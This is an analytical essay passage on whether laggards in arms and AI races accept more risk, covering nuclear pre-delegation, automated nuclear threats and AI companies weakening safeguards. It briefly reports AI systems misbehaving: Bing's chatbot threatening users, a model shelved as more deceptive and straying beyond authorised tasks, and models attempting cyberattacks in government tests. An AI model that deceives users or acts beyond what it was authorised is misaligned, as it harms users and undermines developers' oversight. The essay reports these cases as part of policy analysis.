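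Losing communications creates a similar problem. Lemnitzer worried that if a headquarters were destroyed, his troops would be left with locked weapons, and Ukrainian pilots lose their drones when Russia jams the radio link. NATO and Ukraine both responded by moving part of the decision closer to the weapon, with NATO giving it to a general and Ukraine to software.

Only some actors in an AI race share NATO's fear of being overrun. Ukraine had that fear in 2022, and Taiwan might in a future war, but a company whose model trails a competitor's by six months does not, nor does a government worried about its country's share of the AI industry. Such companies and governments may still take risks, but NATO's record is poor evidence that they will.

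The history of coded locks suggests that safeguards may arrive late. *Safety Not Guaranteed* quotes the researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who argue that the most dangerous period comes just after AI makes something new possible, before people have learned to use it safely. In 1954 NATO planned for immediate nuclear use, but Kennedy did not order the locks until 1962. During those eight years the alliance depended on weapons that some allied crews could probably have used without permission.

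The comparison with autonomous weapons fails in an important way, because a nuclear warhead does nothing until a person decides to use it. Eisenhower delegated that decision to experienced commanders who understood what a nuclear war would mean and could have refused to start one. When a drone chooses its own targets, no such person decides whether to strike. Pre-delegation is therefore evidence that a weaker side will spread authority among more people, but only indirect evidence that it will hand authority to a machine.

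A coded lock also works better for a warhead than for software. The warhead stays safe as long as nobody has the code. A similar lock could prevent an autonomous weapon's launch, but it would not correct a mistake the weapon made afterward. Users would also need a way to supervise or stop the weapon while it was running, and jamming can block that control.

Software is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Ahmed notes that Pakistan has to divide a limited supply of nuclear material among ten types of missile. Anyone who steals a bomb's design still has to obtain the material and build it, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* points out that someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has stolen the weapon itself. The United States could count its warheads in Europe and fit a lock to nearly every one, but a government cannot do the same with a program once thousands of people have copies, since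 any of them may be able to remove its safeguards.

Copies of the same program may also fail together. In the earlier example, 1,000 separate batteries each had a one in 10,000 chance of firing without an order, so the chance of at least one unauthorised launch was nearly 10%. If 1,000 drones run identical software, one unusual situation that they all meet could make every one of them attack the wrong target. The chance of any failure could then be only one in 10,000, but all 1,000 would fail at once. The average number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, so an army that judged the software by how rarely it failed in tests could easily miss the difference.

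Nuclear and autonomous weapons differ even more in the harm a single failure can cause. One unauthorised nuclear shot could have killed thousands of people and started a much larger war, so even Eisenhower, who accepted pre-delegation, spent years tightening its wording. The Russian drone that went wrong in Zaporizhzhia killed three people, and Russia suffered little for it. States may therefore loosen control over small autonomous weapons much more readily than they did over nuclear ones, whether or not they are behind. Small failures also let engineers find and correct faults, which is rarely possible with nuclear forces. States would again have a strong reason for caution with an AI system that could cause harm on a nuclear scale, but such a system might be as easy to copy as any other program.

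## Giving up control to make a threat believable

In the cases so far, a laggard might accept the danger of automation to gain speed, endurance or surer retaliation. In a nuclear crisis, the danger itself can be useful. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war is threatening suicide, so an opponent may expect the leader to back out at the last moment. The opponent can't count on this if the leader has given up control of the decision.

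### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows. The other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat is more convincing, because the boat may tip over whether he wants it to or not. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state that makes such a threat creates a risk of war that it does not fully control. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating such a risk.

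Schelling's purest example is an imaginary black box with a roulette wheel inside. A state switches it on, shows the enemy that nobody can stop it, and lets the wheel spin once a day until the enemy meets the state's demands. Any spin might start a total war. The chance has to be small, because the enemy needs time to comply and both sides are in danger until it does. A risk of 1% a week adds up to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. Schelling also noted that a more automatic device may be less risky, because the enemy has less reason to hold out to see whether the other side backs down.

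*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car leaves the other to choose between losing and crashing. If both drivers do this at once, neither can swerve and they crash.

States can give up some control by handing authority to people. For example, Pakistan's battlefield missiles may frighten India because troops facing defeat might fire them without orders. But the troops would still have to decide to fire, and they might refuse. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, says that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

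A computer that fires whenever an enemy crosses a line is more extreme than Schelling's box. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive. A state with a reliable automatic launcher has no such chance of avoiding war if it wrongly expects its enemy to back down.

### Weakness, superiority and doubts about nuclear threats

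Schelling thought that the side in danger of losing a limited war might have the most use for a risk that both sides share. An army that can stop an invasion with conventional weapons has little reason to make the war more dangerous, but one that can't may do better by raising the chance that both sides lose control of the fighting, since the enemy can reduce that chance by withdrawing.

He imagined a European country with a few nuclear weapons ordering the Soviet Union out of Hungary. Moscow would ignore a threat of outright attack, because carrying it out would be suicidal. So the country instead sends one nuclear missile a day over Soviet territory, each set to explode at a random point unless the Soviets shoot it down first. Neither government wants total war, but neither can be sure of preventing it while the missiles keep coming.

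The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority makes a state bolder. He reasons that a state with more or better nuclear weapons can run a higher risk of nuclear war because it expects to suffer less than its opponent would (summarised by Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study).

Suppose the highest risk of war each side will accept equals the value of what it could lose in the dispute divided by the harm a war would do to it. If the stakes are worth 1 to both sides, and the harm from a war would be 20 for the stronger side and 50 for the weaker side, the stronger side will accept a risk of up to 5% and the weaker side only 2%. But if the weaker side is fighting for something worth 4 to it, such as its independence, it will accept up to 8%. Other researchers, including David Logan and Kyungwon Suh, question whether superiority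 has the effect Kroenig describes.

Kroenig and Schelling also describe different kinds of weakness. Kroenig's weaker side has the inferior nuclear arsenal, while Schelling's is losing a limited war. A state with weaker conventional forces but equal nuclear ones, as Russia roughly is against NATO, would have the motive Schelling describes without the handicap Kroenig describes.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. Using statistics and case studies, they found little evidence that such threats help states take territory or force concessions. In the Kargil War of 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, but its nuclear arsenal did not make India accept this. They conclude that "it is exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable". If that is why these threats fail, states have a reason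 to automate, because automation is meant to make the threat believable.

### Testing automated threats in Britain

No state has openly tried to coerce another with an automatic nuclear launcher, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments. Participants read about a crisis in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine formally ended. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend.

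Putin's threat has three versions. In the ambiguous one, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit one, he says that if NATO does so, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. The automated version adds that an AI system will launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detect the missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the system is on.

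The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then half read the explicit version and half read the automated one. The wording in this study stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that statement out because a real system might include an override. The third used the same softer wording in October 2024 with 117 members of parliament (MPs), each of whom read all three versions.

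Mentioning nuclear weapons had a clear effect. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored an ambiguous threat, compared with 56% if NATO ignored an explicit threat, automated or not. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Participants also became less willing to help Estonia militarily in ways that Putin had not forbidden.

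The extra effect of automation was inconsistent across the three studies. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin personally controlled.

| Study | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Fear that Russia would fire by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up, with strong opposition to crossing the line rising from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
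| Public, 2024 | Up | No significant change | Up |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant change | Up, with support for crossing the line about 9 points lower | No significant change |

On average, MPs put the chance that Russia would fire at 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the explicit one and 39.1% after the automated one. Their opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale, averaged 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0. Automation accounted for about a third of the total rise in opposition, and explicit wording for the rest.

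The result looks different if MPs are divided into those who supported crossing the line and those who didn't. Support was 13.3 percentage points lower after the automated threat than after the ambiguous one, and automation accounted for about nine of those points. In a sample of 117, nine points is about ten people, so neither figure is very reliable.

The results also fit the theory poorly. Automation is supposed to make people back down mainly by convincing them that the weapon will fire. It made people both more likely to believe the threat and more willing to back down only in the first study, which had the strongest wording. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to back down. MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable.

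Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and therefore more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them for backing down from something so unprecedented. Both are plausible, and the second was already part of the researchers' theory, but the survey did not test either. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article about the study.

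The threats also provoked a backlash. In the first study, people who read either kind of explicit threat saw Russia as more threatening than they had after the ambiguous one. They were also more willing to raise military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to any of these reactions, perhaps because alarm was already high. MPs were not asked these questions.

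Such a backlash might not deter a state that is losing a war. Rearmament takes years, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, while a successful threat brings benefits immediately. A government that expects defeat within weeks has little reason to worry about its rival's defence budget in five years.

### What the rival has to believe

In *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, a magazine's extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the nuclear strategist Kahn (2014) imagined an extreme automatic threat, a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. The machine would be frightening and inexorable, but Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it. A state could keep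 control by adding an off switch, but that would give its enemy a reason to think it will back out.

A rival also has to know that the machine exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without telling the United States, which defeats its purpose (Field, 2019, *Strangelove redux*). A secret system can still be useful in other ways. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union did not advertise, could reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch early. North Korea, by contrast, published its law on automatic retaliation, so the law can work as a threat whether or not a machine exists to carry it out.

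Proving that nobody can switch the machine off is harder. A government could hold a test or stake its reputation on a public announcement, but it probably wouldn't show an enemy the source code, which might reveal a weakness. Rivals also know that leaders dislike giving up control and that a bluff would bring the same benefits without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, so their results probably overstate what a state could achieve with an unproven claim.

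But the rival does not have to be certain that the machine exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, and a 20% chance that the leader has installed a machine that is sure to fire. Defying the threat then carries a 28% risk of nuclear war (20%, plus 10% of the remaining 80%). If giving way is a quarter as bad as nuclear war, the rival should give in, although it should have defied a threat that depended on the human leader alone.

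Giving way must also make the rival safer. Let r be the chance of war if the rival defies the threat, a the chance of war if it gives way, W the cost of war and L the cost of giving way. It should give way only if

(r − a)W > L.

In the example, suppose a real machine also has a one-in-five chance of firing by mistake even if the rival gives way. That makes a equal to 4%. Giving way now reduces the risk by only 24 percentage points, so the rival should defy the threat after all.

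In the first study, automation raised British respondents' perceived chance of deliberate use by 12.3 points and of accidental use by more than 13, so by this formula they had no more reason to back down than before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a rival to give in. That makes sense if giving in ends the crisis and lets Russia switch the system off, as in Schelling's example, where the box runs only until the enemy complies. It makes less sense if the system stays on to guard the territory Russia has taken.

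A rival might also respond in ways that no machine could easily prevent. *Credible Commitments* describes "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. For example, NATO could send Estonia weapons and ground troops without using the missiles or aircraft that Putin had named. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to answer an American machine by rushing to build its own. Each side's machine would have a list of forbidden acts, probably starting with the building of such a machine.

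### Would a weaker state be more tempted?

The British experiments could not test whether an automated threat works better for a weaker state, because Schwartz and Horowitz described Russia's military strength in the same way to every participant. The participants were also the ones being threatened and never had to decide whether to automate. The experiments therefore bear on the second premise of the argument about laggards, that riskier automation improves their chances, but not on whether being behind makes them choose it.

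In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state with weaker conventional forces, or one whose battlefield position is worsening, may turn to automated nuclear threats. They add that such a state's threats might be more believable, because a leader who is losing may be willing to gamble for resurrection. This is a reasonable extension of Schelling's argument, but they did not test it. A follow-up could tell some participants that Russia was winning in Estonia and others that it was close to defeat. Better still, it could put military officers in Russia's place and see whether those who were losing chose to automate more often.

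Ambition may matter as much as weakness. Kahn thought that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would build a doomsday machine, mainly because both had too much to lose from upsetting the existing order. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise worry most about states that want to change borders, and such states can be strong. They cite the United States in the Taiwan Strait crisis and Pakistan at Kargil as examples of attempted nuclear blackmail.

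A state could make such a threat even if it lagged in AI, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s using fixed rules and sensors. But a crude system would probably make more mistakes, and a rival would gain less by giving way if it expected the system to fire by accident anyway.

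## Corner-cutting by AI companies that are behind

An AI company that falls behind has more to gain from releasing its product early than from making a threat like Schelling's, because its rivals would be pleased to hear that the product might fail. The first users may keep using it out of habit, and their conversations can help train the next model. A competitive model also attracts engineers and investors. Z.ai, a Beijing developer several months behind the American leaders, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the U.S. government.

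Safety testing delays a release, so skipping it makes a company look closer to the leader than it is. Suppose a company is four months behind and normally tests each model for two months. If it skips the tests, customers see a gap of two months. The gap shrinks only once, because skipping tests on the next model just keeps it at two months. A company eight months behind would still look six months behind, so shorter tests help a close follower most, though they are just as useful to a leader defending a two-month lead.

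A developer can also cut corners by using weaker safeguards than its peers, by breaking or rewriting a promise, or by not publishing a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. A missing report is easy to prove but hard to interpret, because the company may have run the tests without publishing the results.

A case supports the claim about laggards only if it shows that the company was behind, cut a corner and did so to catch up. Motive is the hardest of these to document. Most of the evidence comes from former employees and leaked messages.

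### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots a day apart. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and could use its best model, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had only a few per cent of the market. A Microsoft executive told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion. Google dominated search and had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, partly to protect its reputation.

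Within days of its launch, Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. The Times later reported that a Microsoft executive had warned colleagues in an email that it would be a fatal mistake to "worry about things that can be fixed later".

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that an employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. The team's head said she had passed the evaluation on to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

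Google's case comes close to showing that falling behind makes a company less cautious. Google was cautious while it thought it was ahead and became less so after a rival's success, though its leaders and engineers were much the same. Microsoft is harder to classify because it was far behind in search but level with the leader in chatbots. OpenAI had also hurried, and according to the New York Times, its executives decided to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that another company would release a chatbot first.

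The companies themselves suffered most of the damage. Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake.

### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At a summit in Seoul the year before, xAI had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

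xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the release. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports that year, so the delay was not peculiar to a company that was behind.

xAI also probably did not think it was behind when it released Grok 4. The company claimed the top benchmark scores at the launch, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). It may have formed careless habits during its two years of catching up, but no public evidence connects the missing report to a rival's lead.

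Grok was further behind in popularity, and the evidence of motive is better. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. They described Musk promoting a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to the chatbot. As part of this push, xAI released sexualised AI companions, relaxed its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. At the time, the company had only two or three people working to prevent serious harm, according to ForkLog's summary of the investigation.

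This led to an international scandal over Grok producing sexualised images of real people, including children. The looser rules may still have brought in users. Herald Business reported that two former employees told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content. If these accounts are right, xAI was behind in users and removed a safeguard to attract more. This case fits the claim better than any other from 2025 and 2026.

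Another former employee, the early xAI engineer Devin Kim, has described a different motive. He sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that his own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October, Kim told the New York City Council that his boss had called safety work useless because "AI will kill us all anyway" (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026).

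Someone who believed this would have no reason to be careful, whether the company was first or last. The remark resembles the models in which companies keep racing because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. Kim's allegations are unproven and conflict somewhat with the Post's account, in which Musk himself pressed for looser rules. Both could be true, since Kim was mainly worried about help with bombs and biological weapons, while the Post's sources described sexual content.

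xAI's reporting has since improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

### Meta's attempt to catch up

Meta's spending in 2025 shows that it thought it was behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new group working on "superintelligence".

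In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had loosened its chatbots' safeguards to allow romantic role-play after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained that his teams were being too cautious. Employees remembered him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In August Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

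If the employees remembered correctly, Zuckerberg feared that Meta would fall behind on the next popular kind of social product, as it had on earlier ones. His fear had little to do with the quality of Meta's models. The safeguards Meta removed, like those xAI removed, had made the product less entertaining.

Meta's safety practices improved during its later and much more expensive effort to catch up. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had run more internal and external tests and published a more detailed safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and how it will respond. The reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI after it reshuffled its leadership.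 But they criticised it for keeping its danger thresholds secret and for backsliding on an earlier commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous.

### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

The best-known Chinese developers release open-weight models, and government tests leave little doubt that they are behind. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only two months.

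The two estimates differ because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the leading American model, GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored about 32% and 71%. CAISI combines such results into a single score, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

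CAISI is not neutral, because its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI and a presidential plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and British testers have reached similar conclusions.

The Chinese models also have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, the model had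 to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Whether these companies cut corners depends on the standard used. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published a safety framework, as leading American companies ordinarily do. But they have not lowered a standard of their own, because they never set one of this kind. The institute also warns that the comparison may be unfair, because Chinese companies are mainly subject to binding national rules, while American companies make more voluntary commitments.

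There is even less evidence of motive. No leaked email or account from an overruled engineer shows that DeepSeek or Z.ai weakened a safeguard to catch up. Open release is a simpler explanation for some of the weakness in their safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so the developer benefits less from training the model to refuse.

Moonshot also announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The claim would not predict this decision, because Moonshot was giving up some performance in a field where its previous model had trailed badly.

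Moonshot may have given up little through this restraint. A company that is behind can release its best model without extending the frontier, so Moonshot could keep most of the promise by doing nothing. China had also proposed export controls a week earlier that would ban some AI hacking tools and restrict others, which gave Moonshot a legal reason to be careful. The new model is still good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

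### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap between open-weight models and the leaders vary with the method. An evaluator can find the older leading model closest in performance to a new open-weight model, or fit a trend line to each group and measure the distance between the lines. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers trend lines because matching a model to the next one above or below it can understate or overstate the gap. The gap also depends on the skill tested. In July, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of designing web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A week later, government testers found it well behind in hacking.

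The table gives the main estimates from 2026. Clark (2026) reported AISI's figures for July in *Import AI 465*. The research group Epoch AI published its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), and the researcher Sebastian Raschka published his in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source and month | Model | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
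| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Leading open-weight models | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall benchmark scores | About 3 months |
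| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on three simulated networks | 4–5 months |

The best open-weight model is therefore about three to five months behind. Most estimates from earlier in the year were between four and eight months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking. All of these figures compare released models, so they leave out any models the leading companies haven't released.

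In the worked example of a trailing competitor, the temptation to gamble peaked when the gap was about three-quarters of the spread in the risky method's results. Applying that to AI companies requires knowing the spread in months, which nobody has measured. Suppose a gamble typically leaves a company six months ahead of or behind where it expected to be. A gap of three to eight months is then close to the peak, and under the same assumptions as before, the company should accept a disaster risk of up to roughly 8 to 13%. If the typical variation is only two months, the limit is about 6% for a company three months behind and almost zero for one eight months behind.

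The record suggests a small spread. For two years, open-weight developers have trailed the leaders by several months, and none has overtaken them across the board. This is what one would expect if progress depended mostly on money, chips and skill.

The example also assumed that the winner takes everything, which isn't true of this market. Z.ai's value rose roughly ninefold while its best model was about half a year behind. A company like that doesn't fit the argument's first premise, that the laggard expects to lose if it carries on as it is. The middling size of the gap is therefore only a weak reason to expect open-weight developers to take desperate risks.

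### How the leaders behaved

The leading companies have loosened their own commitments with their rivals in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. The framework now allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly and would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

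OpenAI could use this clause without being behind, as long as it has a careless rival, which could be a laggard. Similarly, people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment began acting less safely after their opponents did. The clause could also make a laggard's influence harder to see, as in some of the race models, because OpenAI would be relaxing its own rules too.

OpenAI's testing has also become faster. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that, partly because of competition, the company was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company has also disclosed that outside testers finished examining a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time.

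Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. That month, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this with a weaker commitment that takes competitors into account. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

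Anthropic would consider slowing down while it was ahead, but it no longer promises to do so if it is behind, which comes close to writing the claim that laggards take more risks into company policy. Anthropic was one of the leaders when it made this change, so fear of losing a lead was enough to weaken the promise. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

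The leaders weakened their pledges while open-weight developers were narrowing the gap. This timing fits the theory that close races are dangerous, since in *Racing to the precipice* a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than to any open-weight developer, so each would have had a close rival even if open-weight developers had not gained ground.

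Leading companies do sometimes accept a delay. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

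OpenAI was at best level with Anthropic that autumn, so it had the same reason to hurry as any close follower. It may have waited because it already had a strong model on sale, and the delay turned out to be short. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product, whatever the danger to everyone else. Still, this was the opposite of corner-cutting, because the company ran its tests and delayed a planned release over the results, at some disadvantage to itself.

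### Safety ratings and capability

A rough test of the claim is whether companies with weaker models also have worse safety ratings. The table uses the Future of Life Institute's index, where 4.3 is an A+. It groups the nine companies only approximately by capability, because no single ranking covers them all.

| Company | Capability, mid-2026 | Safety score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Published safety framework |
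|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Leading | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Leading | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Following | 1.32 | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Following | 0.88 | D | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Following | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | Following | 0.65 | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Following | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Following | 0.33 | Not rated | F | No |

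The three leaders average 2.3 for safety, and the six followers average 0.75. If safety were unrelated to capability, the three most capable companies would have a one in 84 chance of also ranking as the top three for safety.

Among the followers, though, companies that are further behind do not reliably score lower. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested as of May, but DeepSeek scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI also scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, although it has claimed to match or beat the leaders on benchmarks.

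Changes over time fit the claim less well. If being behind makes companies careless, their ratings should improve as they catch up. Open-weight developers' models were closer to the leaders' in hacking ability by mid-2026 than in 2025, yet Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell and Alibaba's stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) had reported promising signs that some followers might close the gap in safety, but by the following summer only Meta had improved its grade. By then the institute had added measures of major safety incidents and military use, as well as another reviewer, so small changes in grade may not mean much.

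A company's score on the index also depends on its openness. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, and the measures include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Four of the six followers did not return the survey. A developer that tested its models carefully but published nothing would score poorly. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are useful because they measured how the models behaved, and they also found weaker safeguards. But they covered only a few companies and a few kinds of misuse.

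Money could explain part of the difference. Fifty safety researchers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is nearly a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue but trivial for Google. But Meta is also very rich and scored far below Anthropic, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, could have paid more than two or three people to work on preventing serious harm.

The leaders may also have stronger safeguards because their models are more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, and the company restricted access to it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, the U.S. government ordered it suspended within days. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average. A developer of weaker models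 can reasonably use lighter safeguards, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader can cause a disaster. But this justification doesn't last long if an open-weight model reaches the leaders' level four or five months later and nobody can recall it.

Regulation does not explain the pattern well. The three companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and European. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has a relatively strict AI law.

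Open release is harder to separate from lag. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are known for open-weight models, and users can remove those models' safeguards. But a developer may release weights partly because it is behind, since if it can't charge as much as the leaders, it may prefer to give its model away to win users. If so, open release is one way that lag weakens safeguards, and comparing only closed models would miss part of the effect.

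The founders' views may matter more than any of this. The institute's reviewers said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI. Anthropic and xAI are a clearer comparison. Both started well behind OpenAI, and the founders of both said they wanted to build AI more safely, but by 2026 Anthropic had the highest safety score of the nine companies and xAI had the third-lowest.

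## Driverless cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

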